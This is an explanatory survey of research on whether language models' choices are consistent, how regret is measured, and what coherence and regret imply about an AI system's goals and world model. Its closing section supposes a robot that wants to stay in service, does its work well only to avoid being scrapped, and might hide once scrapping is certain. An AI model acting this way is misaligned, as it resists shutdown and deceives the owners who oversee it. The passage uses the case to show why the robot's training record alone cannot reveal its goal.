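Language models don't make purchases within a budget, so researchers who apply revealed-preference tests to them have to treat the prompt as the budget and the model's text as the purchase (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). It is simpler to give a model two options and ask which it prefers.

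In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then estimated the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a circle. Random answers would form a circle a quarter of the time. The probability generally fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest models.

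Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus on questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. A single utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. But the paper also reports a "utility-behavior gap", so a model's stated preferences may predict its behavior poorly.

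These tests are less informative about completeness, the axiom that is hardest to defend with money pumps. A model that can't compare two outcomes still has to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model without a firm answer could be indifferent or have a preferential gap. It might also favour whichever option comes first. If it always did, it would choose each outcome half the time across both orders, which would look like indifference.

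Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that many models favour the option in a particular position. They had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and answer immediately with a single letter. When the portfolios were identical, most models nearly always picked the same letter. In their other tests, Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by averaging over both orders of the portfolios.

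Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. The table gives two of the other scores, where 1 is perfect. The first is the share of triples in which a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Random answers would score 0.5. The second measures whether the odds of choosing A over B stay the same when the menu includes a third portfolio worse than both.

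| Model | Transitivity | Independence from a worse third option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 |
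| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 |

A model can get a low score in the last column without changing which option it favours. Suppose it picks A over B nine times out of ten, but only six times out of ten once it also sees a worse option C. Its odds of picking A over B fall from 9 to 1.5, which gives a score of about 0.29, yet it still favours A. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable while the strength of their preferences wasn't. This instability changes which option a model favours mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

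However, the strength of a preference matters when a model has to name a price. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. Suppose a model's answers are $30 for a lamp, $20 for a clock, and $15 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The model consistently ranks the lamp higher, but its first two prices imply that the exchange is worth only $10. If an agent traded at these prices, an exploiter could charge it $15 to exchange its clock for a lamp, then buy the lamp for $30 and sell the agent a clock for $20. The agent would end up with a clock again, but $5 less. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such judgments.

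### Noise or several orderings?

Mazeika and colleagues treat occasional cycles in a model's choices as noise around a single set of utilities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the cycles have more structure than noise would.

Chawla and colleagues gave seven models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The models were DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. If a model has one ordering and the same amount of noise for every item, its choices must follow a rule. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination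 of model and task, the models violated this rule by more than chance would explain. The violations remained significant after the researchers controlled for the wording of the question and the order of the options.

This doesn't quite refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. Suppose B always has a utility of 1 and C always 0, while A's utility has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 5. Then A beats B 54% of the time, B always beats C, and A beats C only 62% of the time. That breaks the rule even though there is only one ordering. But with this kind of noise, the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so majority choices still can't form a circle. Chawla and colleagues found such a circle in GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather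 than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

One proposal is that a model has several consistent orderings and draws one at random for each answer. Suppose it has three equally likely orderings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three. Voters with different consistent rankings can produce the same kind of cycle.

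An agent that draws one of its orderings at random for each offer is much more exposed to money pumps than one that requires all its orderings to agree. With these three orderings, the first agent would accept each swap round the circle two times out of three, while the second would never trade one of these items for another. If a small fee doesn't change the first agent's answers, an exploiter can lead it round the circle repeatedly and collect the fee on each swap. Ordinary noise doesn't protect an agent either, since one that accepts B for A 60% of the time and A for B 40% of the time will also keep paying to go back and forth.

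These risks apply to an agent that makes a series of trades the way the models answered separate questions. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a fresh session, so the model couldn't remember its earlier answers. A model that remembers what it has turned down could refuse to complete a cycle of trades, as Thornley's policy requires when options are incomparable. None of these pairwise tests had a model make a series of paid trades.

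Chawla and colleagues estimated that the effective number of orderings for the runaway car ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with people at about 2.6. Their method is less reliable for estimates above four. Gemma 4 31B also had a single ordering for cities and isotopes, but about three for jokes.

Inconsistency most clearly hurts performance on the factual questions. OLMo 3 7B had an effective 4.9 orderings of cities by size, though only one is right. If a model's answers about three cities form a circle, at least one must be wrong. As with forecasts, perfectly consistent answers can still be wrong.

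### Regret in repeated decisions

Researchers have long used low regret to describe how people learn in games and auctions. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured regret in language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but also GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results describe only older models, but the experiments show how to test for regret.

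In every round, a model read the past losses of each action and gave the probability that it would choose each one next. Park and colleagues did not ask it to minimise regret or tell it how to use the past losses. The losses were random, rose or fell steadily, or went up and down in waves. In most cases the models' regret per round tended to fall, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard learning algorithms. The results were similar in repeated games, including 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.

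No finite record can prove that regret is sublinear, so Park and colleagues used two statistical checks. The first tests whether regret per round falls in more than half of the steps. The second fits total regret to a power of the number of rounds, and the exponent should be below 1 if regret is sublinear. Over 500 rounds of random losses, the estimated exponent was about 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for exponential weights. Doubling the number of rounds would therefore raise GPT-4o's regret by about 80% and exponential weights' by about 52%. In these long runs the model saw only each action's total loss, which made it do relatively worse than when it saw the whole record.

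GPT-4 also did well when the better of two actions alternated every round, a sequence that defeats "follow the leader". It identified the pattern and predicted the next round correctly. But when Park and colleagues made the pattern noisier, they could no longer rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

The same happened against an adversary who gave a loss of 10 to whichever action the model was more likely to choose, and 0 to the other. The two losses add up to 10 in each round, so always playing the better of the two actions loses at most 5 a round on average. A model that chooses one action with a probability of 70% loses 7 a round on average, so its regret is at least 2 a round while it does so. It can keep its regret low only by choosing each action with a probability close to 50%.

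Park and colleagues suggest why models trained on human text might have low regret without being trained for it. If the text records many people's decisions, and each writer left out something she knew about her own situation, a model has only part of the evidence behind each decision. It will then learn to predict a mixture of actions, mostly ones with good records. This resembles a low-regret algorithm called "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to each action's total payoff so far and picks the action with the highest result. The explanation is speculative, since the companies haven't published how they trained these models.

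Park and colleagues also trained small models to minimise regret directly, without showing them the right actions. These models had sublinear regret on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed. Low swap regret, a stronger condition, protects a learner from manipulation. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the theory to swap regret, but only for a very simple network.

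Recent work on repeated games has looked at other measures of success. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that a model will eventually play a Nash equilibrium if it updates its beliefs about its opponents and learns to best-respond to them. It tests this with Qwen 3.5-27B in five games.

None of these studies measures both regret and preference consistency in the same model, so they can't be used to check whether more consistent models have lower regret. The two properties call for different tasks. Park and colleagues wrote the losses into the prompt, so the models had little need for preferences of their own. Mazeika and colleagues asked about outcomes whose payoffs only the model can supply. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios might work for both. An experimenter could have a model choose between the portfolios every round,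 tell it what each one earned and calculate its regret, then check the same model's choices for cycles.

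## What each definition supports about an AI system's goals

People test AI systems for consistency and regret partly to learn what the systems are trying to do. If a warehouse robot pursues a goal and its owners know what that goal is, they can predict a good deal about how it will act in situations they have never tried. Writers on AI have argued that a system has goals if it is immune to money pumps, and economists and computer scientists have inferred goals from low regret.

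### From avoiding losses to pursuing goals

Grace (2021) reconstructs the money-pump argument, without endorsing it, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. According to the argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will, in at least some situations, choose worse by its own standards than if it did. Advanced AI will tend to avoid such choices, because its developers, its competitors and its own efforts all push it to choose well. It will therefore roughly maximise expected utility, which is much the same as pursuing a goal.

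Yudkowsky makes a narrower claim. He expects strong optimisation to remove any inconsistency that leaves the system worse off and is easy to find by computation, so that people can no longer predict one. He allows for exceptions, such as a powerful system that runs fixed algorithms on a great deal of computing power and can't improve itself.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that expected utility excludes no behaviour. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches. We can give a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches, and 0 to every other history. The robot then maximises expected utility, although nobody would say it was pursuing a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses the objection to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed.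 The comment accepts the reasoning but claims that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Advanced AI may still have goals, but Shah's objection shows that we can't infer them from coherence without a further assumption about what the system cares about.

### Fixing what counts as an outcome

One reply is to fix the resources and outcomes beforehand, as in the earlier examples of inconsistent agents. The theorems are then non-trivial even for a bacterium that must use its energy efficiently to find food.

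Suppose the warehouse robot uses all its charge to move two heavy boxes when it could have moved six light ones. If only the number of boxes and the remaining charge matter, it has wasted charge, much as Robert the hospital administrator wasted money.

Shah agrees that the theorems have content for a particular system like this one, where it is often obvious what counts as a resource. He objects to the abstract argument, which is supposed to apply to any intelligent system, whatever it cares about.

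A more general proposal treats two histories as the same outcome unless some process that shapes AI systems is likely to respond to the difference. Developers don't care whether a robot twitches left then right or right then left, so no utility function over these coarser outcomes ranks its actual twitches above all others. But a robot indifferent between all outcomes could still twitch in any way, so we would also have to assume that it isn't indifferent to nearly everything. Shah replies that nobody would build the twitching robot, but that this is a fact about the people who build robots. If the argument depends on such facts, he doesn't think coherence adds much to it.

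### Preferences over time

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo doubts that the axioms apply to observed behaviour at all. The axioms describe an agent's preferences between gambles at one moment, but we observe an AI system taking a series of actions, each of which changes its situation.

If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller who pays to go round her triangle of cities may simply like the round trip. Even if outcomes are momentary states of the world, she doesn't return to exactly the state she left, because she is a little older and remembers the journey. We ignore such details when we judge people, but no theorem requires an AI system to ignore the same ones.

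Using momentary states also excludes some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah suggests a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

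Ngo adds that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He concedes that this matters less for a very capable AI, which could do so much to fulfil its utility function that it would have good reason to preserve it. But he concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk about "goal-directedness" instead, since that term is openly subjective. He later lost confidence that his two definitions of coherence were useful, but stood by the broad argument.

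His examples are a serious problem for a theorem about all intelligent systems, but less of a problem for predictions about a particular robot. Its owners can describe outcomes in more detail than a snapshot but less than a complete history, for instance by recording which boxes it has delivered so far this week. They then have to justify that level of detail using what they know about the robot.

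### A pressure towards consistency

Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter even if it rules out no behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function to fit its actions.

In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer could say that both couples want to be parked, but the second couple has a reason to change and will probably drive off once they settle the argument. A twitching robot whose real preferences conflict may likewise change its behaviour, if it can notice the conflict and correct it.

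Grace also considers a robot that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. A dealer could pump it by selling it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and buying the red ball back for ten. She thinks the robot is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to develop a preference for an elaborate sequence of trades. The robot would then want roughly the same things as before and waste less in getting them, so it would look more goal-directed.

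AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, lists what has to be true before an agent will correct itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely losses are large enough for it to give the problem priority.
- It responds to the losses by becoming more consistent, rather than by deciding that losing money must be good.
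- It can change its own preferences.

Developers might make the correction instead. If you won't pay $13 for a red ball but your AI assistant buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have a reason to fix the assistant.

Grace doesn't claim that advanced AI must become goal-directed. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. The arguments may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. Shah replied briefly that he had meant something different from the claim she was answering.

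An agent under this pressure only has to stop the losses, and it can do that without becoming a utility maximiser. The robot with the red balls, for example, could remember what it has turned down, as under Thornley's policy. Becoming more consistent also doesn't make an agent's goal more ambitious, since a robot that wants only to finish today's deliveries can be perfectly consistent.

### Low regret needs a payoff

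Regret depends on the payoff someone has chosen, as with the commuter who drives over the bridge for the view. If the payoff is 1 whatever happens, the warehouse robot and the robot twitching on the floor both have zero regret.

Every system meets the regret standard if the payoff is constant, just as every system meets the money-pump standard if its utility function can be defined over whole histories. With a more informative payoff, low regret shows how well a system serves a particular goal, but not that the system has that goal. For example, a robot that blindly follows a fixed route has zero regret when scored on deliveries if the boxes always happen to lie along that route.

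Still, if we assume that an agent has low regret and know roughly what kind of thing it wants, we can infer its goal from its behavior. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer how much a click is worth to each advertiser bidding for space beside search results. They assume that this value stays fixed, but not that advertisers use a particular learning method or have correct beliefs about their rivals.

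Suppose a lower fixed bid would have brought an advertiser 0.2 fewer clicks per auction and saved 10 cents. A higher fixed bid would have brought 0.1 more clicks and cost another 8 cents. If a click is worth v dollars and the advertiser's regret is at most r dollars per auction, then

0.2v − 0.1 ≥ −r, from the comparison with the lower bid, and

−0.1v + 0.08 ≥ −r, from the comparison with the higher bid.

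With zero regret, v must be at least 0.5 and at most 0.8. If we allow more regret, the range widens:

| Regret allowed per auction | Possible value of a click |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 to $0.80 |
| 2 cents | $0.40 to $1.00 |
| 5 cents | $0.25 to $1.30 |
| 10 cents | $0 to $1.80 |

The more regret we allow an agent, the less we can infer about its goal from its behaviour. If we allow the advertiser a regret of 10 cents, we can't even tell whether it values clicks.

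An analyst who doesn't know how much regret to allow can choose the value that makes regret smallest. Here that value is 60 cents. The advertiser's regret is then −2 cents, because its varying bids did better than either fixed bid. Nisan and Noti used this method in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), trying every whole-number value from 1 to 60. The method gave a single value for 119 of 120 bidders and a range of 49 to 52 for the other.

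Nekipelov and colleagues estimated from Microsoft's auction data that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below what a click was worth to them. The estimated regret was tiny for some of each advertiser's listings but well above zero for most, which suggests that the advertiser was still learning.

Inferred values can help predict what an agent will do when conditions change. Hartline reports that a 2021 method by Noti and Syrgkanis, built on this approach, was better than standard methods at predicting how bidders responded to changes such as a different supply of advertising space. But all these methods assume that advertisers want clicks and dislike paying for them. If an advertiser were bidding to exhaust a rival's budget, the calculation could still produce a value per click, which would be misleading.

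### Watching an agent that is still learning

Nekipelov and colleagues know what other bids would have earned, but an observer who sees only an agent's actions can infer much less. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a predictor who watches a learner and tries to work out the rewards it is learning to collect.

If the learner has low regret, the predictor can find a good action by assuming that the learner's last action is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the predictor's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the learner's regret. For example, if the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is 167, the predictor's total shortfall is at most 168.

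But the predictor can't count on learning anything about the other actions. Suppose a commuter can take the bridge, the tunnel or a ferry, and always takes the bridge. He has no regret whether only the bridge gets him to work or all three routes are equally good. His actions are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to tell the cases apart, and in at least one case the predictor's estimates of the rewards will stay wrong however long he commutes. If the bridge closes, the predictor can't tell which route he will take.

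The predictor can learn more if the commuter sometimes takes worse routes in a regular way. Under Boltzmann rationality, a common model of imperfect choice, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably it picks better actions. If β is 1 and the commuter settles into taking the bridge on 60% of days, the tunnel on 30% and the ferry on 10%, then the bridge is worth ln 2 (about 0.69) more to him than the tunnel, and the tunnel ln 3 (about 1.10) more than the ferry. If β is 2, both differences are half as large.

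Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting choices in this way recovers the relative rewards over time if the learner keeps trying every action and its estimates converge on the truth. The predictor must know β and trust the model. They concede that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning well, since a perfect Boltzmann agent has to estimate every reward correctly.

### Low regret on many tasks requires knowledge

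Low regret can reveal a lot about what an agent knows, even though it reveals little about the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that is given a goal and tries to achieve it. A goal may include alternatives, and it may have several steps, such as fetching a box, taking it to the loading door and then recharging. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

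The theorem uses a failure rate, δ, in place of regret. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. It also assumes that the environment is finite, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can observe it fully and get from any state to any other.

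Under these assumptions, we can work out a world model from the agent's choices alone. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability of some transition is P, the estimate's error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the loading door opens 70% of the time when the robot pushes it. We ask the robot to push the door 100 times and commit in advance, by its first move, to one of two results: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent robot will commit to "more than k" when k is well below 70 and to "at most k" when k is well above 70. By varying k and seeing where the robot's choice changes, we can learn that the probability is about 0.7 without watching it push the door.

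The bound depends heavily on the depth of the goals:

| True probability | Depth of goals | Failure rate | Error at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. But in the last row, the possible error is larger than the transition's probability, so the agent's model might treat the transition as impossible. This matters for safety because serious accidents are often rare.

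Richens and colleagues also tested agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption didn't hold. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals for the next step, even perfect performance gives no information about the transition probabilities.

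### Average regret and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with low average regret. Regret here is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The paper also allows the agent to choose at random.

The proof treats each choice as a bet. If an event has a 75% chance of happening, an agent that bets against it succeeds 25% of the time, two-thirds less often than one that bets on it. If all the bets are at least this lopsided and the agent's average regret is 2%, it can bet the wrong way at most 3% of the time.

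For a fully observed environment, one version of Nayebi's bound on the average error of the recovered world model is

1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average regret),

plus a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts in each test. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the bound is about 0.047. That looks accurate, but in an environment with 20 states the average transition probability is only 0.05, so a model that put every probability at zero would do almost as well. With an average regret of 0.1%, a sharper form of the bound gives about 0.009, which does require real knowledge.

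Nayebi also covers agents that can't see everything, a case Richens and colleagues left open. Suppose the robot is in a corridor and must bet on whether the lift will come. The chance is 75% if it saw the lift working earlier and 25% if it saw the lift stuck. The corridor looks the same either way, so a robot that doesn't remember must bet the same way in both cases, and its average regret over the two is at least a third. If a tenth of its tests come from such pairs, its average regret over all tests is at least 3.3%, so a robot with lower regret must remember something about the lift.

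Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because a robot should bet on the lift coming whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To estimate the probability, we can let the robot choose between betting on the lift and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.5%, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 0.0125, so the typical error is at most about 0.11.

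If changing conditions can reverse the best bet, the robot must also keep track of which conditions hold. Nayebi compares the function of the lasting internal variables that do this to that of emotions, without claiming that the agent feels anything. These variables record the robot's circumstances, so they aren't evidence of a lasting goal. Nayebi also stresses that the structure an agent needs depends on the tasks used to test it. An agent can have low regret without remembering a distinction that no task depends on.

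Neither paper infers what an agent wants. Richens and colleagues use an agent's behaviour and its goal to infer a model of its environment, so they have to know the goal at the start. They contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour and a model of its environment. Their agent also accepts whichever goal it receives, which is hardly evidence that it has one lasting goal of its own. They claim only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

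### Two robots with the same record

Suppose two warehouse robots have almost no regret on any of their training tasks. One simply does the task it receives. The other wants to stay in service as long as possible, and does its tasks well because the owners scrap robots that don't. They know the warehouse equally well, and both could have preferences that no money pump can exploit.

If the owners set a new task in the same warehouse, the world-model theorems give some reason to expect that either robot has the information needed to do it. This is a claim about ability, since a robot may not use that information for the new task.

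They can expect less if the warehouse changes. Suppose a warning light is always on when the loading door is locked. A robot can plan perfectly in the old warehouse without knowing whether the light's circuit locks the door or the lock switches on the light. If somebody disconnects the light, the robot needs to know which controls the other. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt to show that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one.

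An average can also hide failures in unusual situations. A robot with an average regret of 1% may fail completely in one situation out of a hundred.

Immunity to money pumps, by contrast, covers every possible situation, including those absent from training. If the owners knew that a robot was immune and foresaw the offers it would face, and also knew what it wanted, they could predict that it wouldn't knowingly pay for something it could keep for free. But they couldn't establish immunity from the training record alone, and knowing that the robot was immune wouldn't let them determine which of the two robots they had.

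If the owners announced that they would scrap the robot tomorrow whatever it did, the first robot would keep making deliveries. The second would no longer have a reason to, and might use its knowledge of the warehouse to hide.

The owners can tell the robots apart only in situations where the two goals lead to different actions. They might, for example, ask a robot to carry its own replacement to the charging bay. Richens and colleagues cite a similar result for inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer can fully determine an agent's rewards only by knowing its best behaviour in several environments.
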